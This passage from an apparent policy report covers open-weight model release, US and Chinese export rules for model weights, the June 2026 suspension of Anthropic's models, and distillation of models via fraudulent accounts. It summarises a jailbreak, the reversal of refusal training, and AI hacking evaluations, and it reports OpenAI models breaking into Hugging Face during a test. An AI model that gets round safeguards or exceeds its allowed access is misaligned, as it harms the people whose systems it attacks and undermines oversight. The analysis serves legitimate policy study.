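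The other exercise simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3, which anyone could soon download, completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, with no human help after the testers gave it initial access to the network. Because it had that access and no one was defending the network, the result applies to small and badly protected systems.

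The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. So an attacker choosing between the two would have found the difference in usable help smaller than the difference in scores.

Safeguards also don't last on an open-weight model. The main safeguard that stays with the weights is training to refuse harmful requests, and UK AISI says people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily.

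Moonshot tried to remove hacking skills from K3.1 Pro by taking cyber-related material out of the training data and practice tasks while keeping general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had scored 33 per cent.

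The measures made the model fail twice as often as it otherwise would have, but the rest of its training had raised its hacking score far more than the filtering lowered it. Finding a flaw in a program uses much the same skill as fixing one, so it may be impossible to make a model excellent at programming and poor at hacking. Filtering is still harder to undo than refusal training, because a recipient has to find suitable material and teach the model the missing skill, though someone with enough chips could do it.

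Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is sensible but loose. The models most capable of hacking are closed, and their developers restrict who may use them for it. An open model could match them without extending the frontier and still give most attackers a capability they had never had.

There is less evidence about actual harm than about capability. The tests by Moonshot and the two institutes measure what models can do in controlled settings, not how often criminals use them. Criminals can also try to misuse closed models.

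Price is one reason to expect attackers to choose open models. In UK AISI's tests, one attempt at the simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

Speed matters too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for its security fixes before the finished update reaches users, so an attacker needs only to turn a fix into a working attack before the update arrives. In an October experiment, Epoch AI gave such fixes to the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

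The published findings on biological weapons are about safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. That is a reason for concern, but not evidence that anyone has used an open model to make a weapon.

### The case for release

Supporters of open weights value independence most. A hospital or a ministry can run K3 on its own machines without sending data to a foreign company, and nobody else can change the model or switch it off. It still depends on a few chip suppliers, mostly American, and its downloaded model falls further behind each month unless the developer publishes another. But having a model three months behind the frontier is far better than having none because a foreign supplier closed the account.

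Open weights also let outsiders examine a model. UK AISI uses them for safety research that it could not do through a hosted service. One reply is that weights are numbers, not readable instructions, so outsiders can probe them but can't look up what a model will do. Another is that a developer could share its weights with a few trusted laboratories without publishing them. That would allow much of the research, but the developer would choose who scrutinizes its model.

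The argument that open models help defenders is more contested. Moonshot says they let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Attackers can use the same model to check the same software, and they need to find only one flaw, whereas a defender has to find it, write a fix and get everyone to install it. The Firefox experiment suggests that attackers gain more from speed than defenders do. Over a longer period defenders may come out ahead, because attackers can't use a flaw that has been fixed everywhere.

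Defenders who can use the best closed models have a head start, and UK AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare. But many defenders can't use those closed models. According to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the American companies allow only a few hundred approved organisations to use their most capable hacking models, and nobody choosing those organisations can anticipate who will be attacked next. It concludes that most states may have to build their defences on open models for now. The American companies could approve more foreign users, and they probably should, but they would still be deciding who qualifies, which is close to what India disliked about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

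### The case against release

The main objection is that nobody can recall a published model. If researchers find in six months that K3 is good at something dangerous, Moonshot can correct its hosted version and the next release, but not the copies people have already downloaded. A safety test before release therefore has to be right the first time. Testers tend to underestimate models, because users later find ways to get better performance from them. UK AISI acknowledges that its results for open models are probably slightly too low for this reason.

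Developers reply that one release makes little difference when others are about to do the same, and the facts partly support them. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and Amazon released an open model in December. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* quotes a security company's view that GLM-5.2 was less significant than Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model known for its hacking ability, but would have been as significant if released six months earlier.

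However, every developer can use this argument to excuse itself, and it holds only as long as the others publish. It is also much weaker for the leading model. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Amazon's model, the best American open one. A three-month delay would have helped people repairing software.

The other objection is that nobody can watch how people use a published model, whereas a company that hosts its own model can notice a customer planning an attack. Supporters of closed models should not exaggerate this advantage, because monitoring sometimes fails. In July 2026, two OpenAI models with unpublished weights broke into Hugging Face, the website from which people download K3, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. But monitoring does catch some attackers, and with a downloaded model there is no account to close and no record to examine.

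The balance of benefit and danger depends largely on how a new release compares with what attackers can already use. If it adds little to that, hospitals, researchers and small states still benefit, and the additional danger is slight. The decision is harder when a release is well ahead of every other open model at hacking or biology. K3.1 Pro may have been such a release. In Moonshot's results, it scored 74.7 on the browser test that the two institutes had used in July, against 54.4 for GLM-5.3, although the two models' scores were much closer on a second test of the same kind.

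### Compared with handing over a weapon

Publishing weights resembles an arms transfer in that the recipient gains a capability without making it, but the consequences for the sender differ. A state that gives away a warhead has one fewer and must live with a newly armed neighbour or ally. Moonshot still has K3 after a million downloads. It risks losing business to other companies that sell the use of its model, and its licence addresses that risk. Self-interest has restrained most nuclear powers most of the time, but it does little to restrain a company whose product harms strangers.

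An open-weight release also has no chosen recipient. Export licensing and the Arms Trade Treaty both depend on checking the buyer, which is impossible when anyone can download the weights. A release is more like Fouchier's paper than an arms sale in this respect, and an official who wants to control it has to base the decision on the model alone.

The recipient also needs much less tacit knowledge than Libya needed to use what it bought from the Khan network. Moonshot's download page includes a one-line command that starts K3 on a suitable machine. Serving a model this large to many users takes good engineers, but they are more common than weapon designers, and cloud companies will do the work for a fee. Users can also ask the model itself how to use it. Using the model to break into a well-defended network or grow a virus in a laboratory still takes skill.

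Khan sold his customers the means to make a weapon, but not the weapon itself. Moonshot's release of K3 is closer to the reverse, because it passes on a working model but only part of what anyone would need to make another. The missing part is mostly chips, data and experienced staff. A government that wanted to keep others from building frontier models would therefore gain little by stopping K3's release and much more by controlling chips. If it were concerned about what people can do with an existing model, it would have to control the weights.

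## Export rules for model weights in the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have each written an export rule for the weights of the most capable AI models. Neither rule limits what a company may train at home. The American rule took effect in January 2025, but the government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The Chinese rule is still a draft, although exporters already have to register.

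### The American category for closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export licensing, issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule was about chips, but it also contained the first American export control on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The new category, 4E091, applied to what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

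A closed model fell into 4E091 if its training, including any later fine-tuning, had taken 10²⁶ operations or more, according to Mondaq (2025). Kimi K3's main training run took an estimated 10²⁵ operations. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ would need about 30,000 of the same chips for three months. BIS believed that no model had yet reached the threshold but expected some to reach it soon. The category covered the weights, not necessarily the model's design or the code around it.

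Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS would presume refusal unless the destination was on a short list of allied countries. The same presumption applied to recipients in those countries whose parent company was in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An exception let companies headquartered in the listed countries receive weights without a licence if they met certification and reporting requirements. So a Japanese bank could have obtained a large closed model to run on its own machines, while a Brazilian bank should have expected a refusal. BIS also relaxed the deemed-export rule for permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries, so those companies did not need a licence for each foreign engineer who worked with the weights.

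The rule also applied to weights trained abroad. If a foreign company used American chips to train a closed model above the threshold, American export law covered the weights wherever they went next. A French developer that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed the US government's permission to deliver it to that Brazilian bank. This was a very broad claim of authority, because almost every developer near the frontier outside China relies on Nvidia.

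### Published weights and the moving floor

4E091 did not cover published weights, however large the model. A closed model needed a licence only if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and was at least as powerful as the most powerful published model. BIS measured power only by the number of training operations, so the threshold would rise if a published model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

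Suppose an American company trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations when the largest open model used 5 × 10²⁵. The company needs a licence to send the weights to Brazil and will probably not get one. Then another developer publishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Because the company's model used fewer operations than the new open one, the company can now send its weights to Brazil without a licence. A second closed model, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would still need one.

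This was reasonable because a government gains little by keeping a model from a bank that can download a better one. But the number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to its capability. Developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing, so a large, inefficient open model could have freed much more capable closed models from the controls.

The measure could also fail in the other direction. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI's estimate that by 20 October 2026 no released Chinese model had taken more than roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. K3 therefore could not have raised the compute threshold for requiring a licence. A closed American model trained with 10²⁶ operations would still have needed one, even if K3 outperformed it on every task.

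It also did not matter who published the larger model, so a developer in Paris or Beijing could have lifted the American government's control over an American company's weights without the consent of the government or the company.

A further allowance let companies adapt open models and keep the results private without making them subject to export controls, provided they added no more than 10²⁵ operations of their own training, or 10 per cent of the training operations if that was more. Without the allowance, any company that privately fine-tuned the largest open model would have slightly exceeded the floor for controls.

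### Eighteen months unenforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to publish a notice completing the rescission in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

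The notice did not appear for eighteen months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026, but the draft was withdrawn in March. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. In July, National Law Review pointed out that 4E091, the worldwide licence requirement and the provision on models trained abroad were all still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

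Many sources nevertheless date the rescission to 2025. The Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* treated it as complete when the administration announced it, and ChinaTalk gives the date as May 2025. A November 2026 article in National Law Review (2026) makes the same mistake, although the blog it came from had corrected it four months earlier. The error matters because the government could have resumed enforcement at any time without a new rule or a warning, so a company that exported covered weights during those months was relying on a press release.

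On 16 November 2026, BIS released the rule that finally ended the framework, and expected it to take effect on publication three days later, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describe the rule as the framework's formal rescission. The rest of the rule covers chips and rented computing power.

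It is unclear from this history whether 4E091 would have worked, because no model met the threshold when BIS wrote the category and BIS stopped enforcement before companies had to comply. In June 2026, when the US government wanted to keep particular models from foreigners, it sent Anthropic a letter under other powers.

### Weights trained on licensed chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on selling chips to China, contains a narrower control on weights. Before the rule took effect on 15 January 2026, BIS presumed that it should refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter certifies that it meets certain conditions. For example, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the computing power of a product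 sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has sold to American customers.

If the Chinese buyer or another user of the chips rents computing power to others, the exporter must verify that neither the cloud company nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The cloud company and its customers also may not give military or other forbidden users remote access to anything trained on the chips.

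This condition has no minimum model size, so it covers the weights of a small translation model as well as those of a frontier model. It also has no exception for publication. On its face, a Chinese developer that rented these chips and then published its model's weights would break the condition, because the weights would reach people the licence does not name. 4E091, by contrast, allowed publication. It is unclear whether BIS intended this difference or did not consider open releases when it wrote a paragraph about cloud companies.

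This particular condition does not apply to a Chinese laboratory that buys the chips only for its own use. Enforcement also depends on the American chip seller finding out what its Chinese customer's own customers do with their files. The Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly restricts what buyers may pass on, but reactors and centrifuges are much easier to track than files.

### China's draft catalogue

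Since 2001 China has regularly revised a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies whose export would be banned and 17 that would need a licence. The proposed bans cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law, and certain tools that use AI to write malicious code and disguise it from security software.

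Large models in general come under the licensing group. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft covers the core technology of any model that meets one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

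Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both read the entry as covering models on the basis of size alone. They treat "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, as a separate entry, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe as having its own exclusions. Some early reports made the entry on model size sound narrower. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes models that have two trillion parameters and were also trained on important data.

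In the Chinese draft, "core technology" includes weights, source code, the model's design, methods for making training and use more efficient, and important checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Someone who downloads K3 does not get most of these. The draft therefore covers the means to make a frontier model as well as the finished model, whereas the American category, 4E091, covered only the finished model.

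The first test is the same as the American threshold, and by Epoch AI's estimates no Chinese model met it in October. The second test matters more for now. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters.

These two thresholds are much further apart than they look. Chinese developers favour designs like K3's, which reduce computation by using only a small part of the model at a time. A two-trillion-parameter model built in K3's proportions would have about 74 billion active weights. Training it on as much text as K3's predecessor was trained on would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. If Beijing had copied only the American number, it would have missed its own best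 models. However, developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stop just short of two trillion.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. ChinaTalk reports that a model could qualify through overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency "or others", and the draft does not specify whose ranking counts. A cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone. A model might also need a licence one month and not the next because a competitor had overtaken it. The ministries could use this vagueness to cover almost any successful model.

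### What would count as an export

In its answers to reporters on 16 October, the Commerce Ministry gave the basic test, which is whether restricted technology leaves China. The table shows how this test applies to the ways a Chinese model can reach foreign users.

| How the model goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
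| A lightweight version runs on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs them itself | Needs an export licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Needs a licence, which the ministry promises will be automatic |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

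Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a company exports its model when it copies the weights to its own data centre in another country, even if it keeps every right to the model and nobody else handles the files. Letting customers use the model through an interface is not an export because the weights stay where they are, although customers can still distil the model. The exclusion for devices is less clear because the ministry has not defined "lightweight", and a compressed copy of a very large model may keep much of its ability.

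The public-domain exemption is as circular as the European one in the bird flu case, but the Chinese draft at least gives first publication its own procedure. A developer would need permission, as Fouchier did, but the ministry says it would come almost as soon as the developer files the papers. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts anyone yet knows what this means in practice. Officials could not test a model before its release and still approve it on the day the developer files.

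### Registration and K3.1 Pro

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Akin's account, posted on 20 November, still describes the entries as proposals, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. So no Chinese company yet needs a licence under the proposed entries.

Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list must first register the details in a system run by China's Commerce Ministry. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that this includes exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The rule on foreign control would cover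 deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities forced the two companies to reverse that deal after a security review.

Exporters state the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price in the registration, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). An open release has no particular recipient or destination, and no price. But the form also has a space for exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this space may be meant for open releases.

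At least two developers seem to have read it that way. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a Chinese state-media account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. If this is right, registration took them less than a week. The statement was presumably also meant to reassure other companies.

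Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro the next day. The model has three trillion parameters, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), well above the draft's threshold. Inc. Russia (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear whether the registration duty would apply to the new model's weights, but that K3's were unaffected because they were already public. The duty's wording probably did cover the new weights, since an open licence allows people abroad to use the technology. Neither Moonshot nor the ministry seems to have said publicly whether the company registered. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the date it had promised, so any registration did not delay them.

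The catalogue will not cover weights published before it becomes final, so ChinaTalk expects developers to rush out models that exceed the thresholds. Moonshot may have timed its release for this reason, but it was already releasing models every few months.

### Beijing's motives

The Commerce Ministry's stated reason is security. It warned that terrorists or other "malicious entities" could use some of these technologies against power grids, defence systems and government networks, and said that restrictions would help keep AI under human control. This explains the ban on exporting tools that write malicious code much better than it explains the entry on large models. How many people use a model, or how cheaply its developer trained it, has little to do with whether it can be used to attack a power grid. A ministry worried mainly about terrorists would also be unlikely to promise an automatic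 licence to developers who want to release the weights to everyone.

Protecting trade secrets is a better explanation for that entry. ChinaTalk classes it with the controls that are mainly about intellectual property, and the list of core technologies matches what open developers usually keep to themselves. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, the revision would prevent "the outflow of core technologies", and the trade scholar Cui Fan says it would stop others from cherry-picking Chinese advances. The Chinese leadership may not see this motive as separate from security, since Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

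Several analysts think Beijing also wants bargaining power. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply of open models, without doing so now. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, sees the move as a response to Western governments' restrictions. China set a precedent in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. The ministry denies targeting any country.

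This last motive fits the design of the draft best, though the evidence for it is indirect. Protecting trade secrets would explain what is on the list, but not why a government would require a licence for open releases and promise in advance to grant it. The requirement makes sense if officials want to know what is leaving the country and to be able to stop it later. The ministry has also offered extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it can withhold for exports to other countries. The American rule's list of allies worked in much the same way.

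### The exemption for published weights

Both governments exempted weights that are already public, which is the easiest part of their rules to criticize. Under 4E091, the United States would probably have refused a company a licence to send the weights of a large closed model to one Brazilian bank. If the company had published the same weights online, it would have needed no licence, and anyone could have downloaded them, including the bank and the Chinese army.

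The exemption could also have rewarded companies for publishing model weights. A developer that failed to get a licence could have removed the need for one by releasing the weights to the public. If its model was the largest one published, the release would also have exempted its competitors' smaller closed models.

The usual defence of exempting published weights, that nobody can control what is already public, applies to copies people have downloaded but not to the first release, which a government could still prevent. A better defence is that BIS could leave publication alone because owners were unlikely to publish. In early 2025 the companies with the largest models made their money by selling access and did not want to give away models that had cost so much to train. This argument is weak for a company like Moonshot, which gives away its best model to win users and has come within a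 few months of the frontier.

Supporters of the exemption also object to letting a government decide what people may publish. Their worry is reasonable, and the Dutch licence for the bird flu paper shows how quickly such a power can reach ordinary research. But weights are easier to separate from research than Fouchier's methods were from his findings. A government could require a licence to release the weights of a few very large models without restricting any paper about them. The burden would fall on the hospitals, small states and safety researchers who rely on open models, and it would be heavy if officials often refused licences.

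China would require a licence for first publication and promises to grant it. This would not block any releases for now, but officials would learn of each one beforehand and could later delay or refuse one without writing a new rule. The same announcement is stricter about biology: it would ban exports of techniques for making germs more transmissible or dangerous, and its public-domain exemption covers only the AI technologies.

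## Access to models and chips without transfer

People can use a model on its owner's servers without receiving the weights, and a company can rent computing power in someone else's data centre without receiving the chips. Lord Chalfont's terms, "proliferation" and "dissemination", don't fit such access, because the user has neither made the capability nor received it. In 2026 the US government applied export law to both kinds of access, first for two of Anthropic's models and later for chips in foreign data centres. It also had to deal with distillation, in which a customer uses access to one model to improve another.

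### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

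The requirement covered anyone who was neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that controls on employees might shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking people as they logged in would not have been enough, because many companies build a model into their own software. An American firm's sales tool could send the model a request from an employee in Canada without anyone deciding to export anything. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic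 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns customers about such tools and calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed restricted until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, and it went back on sale the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious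 flaws in its safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

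David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that the administration used export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. One unnamed official gave a similar account in Axios' *Scoop*, adding that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. That official is the only source for this additional reason. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that officials may also have acted because they feared that a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report also has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody ever raised the matter with it.

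Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the export licensing agency, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ..." (S&P Global, 2026). The model had not been disseminated in the 1960s sense of the word, since its weights never left the servers. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

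In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the jailbreak was narrow. It later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

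These tests are good evidence that the Amazon report had not exposed a new danger, although they come from the company with the most to lose. They do not rule out a worse jailbreak, and Anthropic expects somebody will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

Hoefer distinguishes two standards a government might use. It could control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or it could control any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's tests matter a great deal under the first standard but hardly at all under the second. In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had judged all models alike. With the first question, they were in effect asking which standard Commerce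 was applying.

The best argument for the broader standard is that a government "can't un-export a capability", as Hoefer puts it. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the related case for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. Both arguments are much stronger for weights than for a hosted model. The government could have left Fable running and cut it off when a serious jailbreak appeared, though it would have had to rely on Anthropic noticing the jailbreak in time.

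### What had Anthropic exported?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for using the second power, but it finds no precedent for using that power against every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

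Neither power helps the government unless something was exported. The weights would fit export law most easily, because they are the technology itself, but they stayed on the servers. A control on them would have affected only the foreign employees who could handle them. The dormant 4E091 category had the same limit.

The model's answer is a second candidate for what is exported. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. An answer certainly passes to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter controlled two whole models and mentioned no kind of answer. An order based on this theory would have required Anthropic to block certain answers, which its filters were already meant to do.

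The letter seems to have treated access as the export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it explained that being able to reach technology is not a "release" unless the technology is actually revealed. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that power.

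The Harvard essay considers the reply that access amounts to release because a customer can distil the model. It compares distillation to recovering source code, which people write and read, from object code, which computers run. An expert can do this with a lot of work, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison is fair, though distillation may take less work, because it only requires training another model to do some of the same things, not recovering the original.

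On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued the Commerce Department, arguing that the order exceeded its powers. The department lifted the order a week later. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licences normally go through, and that companies now know BIS has the tools to limit how far models spread.

### What Anthropic reported about distillation

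Anthropic and its competitors routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell access to in China. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges focused on Claude's strongest abilities, mainly programming, using other software and working through problems in several steps. Some requests collected answers for a new model to imitate. Others had Claude grade another model's answers against set criteria, so that the developer could reward good answers during training.

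When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. A company distilling a hosted model can draw on its supplier's latest work for as long as the accounts stay open, whereas the Khan network's customers were stuck with old centrifuge designs.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Moonshot has since denied that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation and credited changes to the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). China's commerce ministry responded that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research, according to an English version of its statement published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That may well be true, but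 the cases differ if the Chinese developers had published their weights under licences that allow distillation.

Anthropic's attributions rest mainly on its own records, with support from other companies in some cases. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls. In September it attributed further attempts to several developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). OpenAI separately linked some people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning.

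### How much capability passes through answers

The number of exchanges does not show how much a model learned from them. Even if each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges were very long, at 10,000 tokens (fragments of text), the total would be 34 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. That is too little text to replace the main training run, in which a model gets most of its general knowledge.

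They can still matter a great deal in later training, which needs far fewer examples. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with models it was free to use. It trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own much larger R1. The trained model scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by having it practise on problems instead, it scored 47.0 per cent. Moonshot's alleged exchanges number about four times as many as those 800,000 examples, and DeepSeek's own alleged 150,000 exchanges less than a fifth as many.

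But R1's solutions included its full reasoning. American companies usually hide their models' reasoning, which makes the models harder to distil. Distillation had worked less well in 2023, when a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the answers thought the copies were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that the copies had mostly picked up its style and improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

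Outside specialists also disagree about how much distillation matters. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues that distillation gives Chinese developers faster and larger gains than they would make alone, saves their scarce computing power, and spreads further when other Chinese developers distil the resulting model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly slow the intermediate releases, which depend on later training. An expert quoted by DW attributes much of one leading Chinese model's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. None of them has measured how much of a particular model's ability came from Claude, and outsiders would need the developer's training records to do so.

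When K3 came out, White House officials went further and said that Moonshot had built it by stealing the capabilities of Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. If they meant Fable 5, it is hard to believe that this explains the whole model. Fable was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and K3 went on sale on 16 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access. It could have used Fable's answers to polish a nearly finished model, but not for the main training run.

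### The American response to distillation

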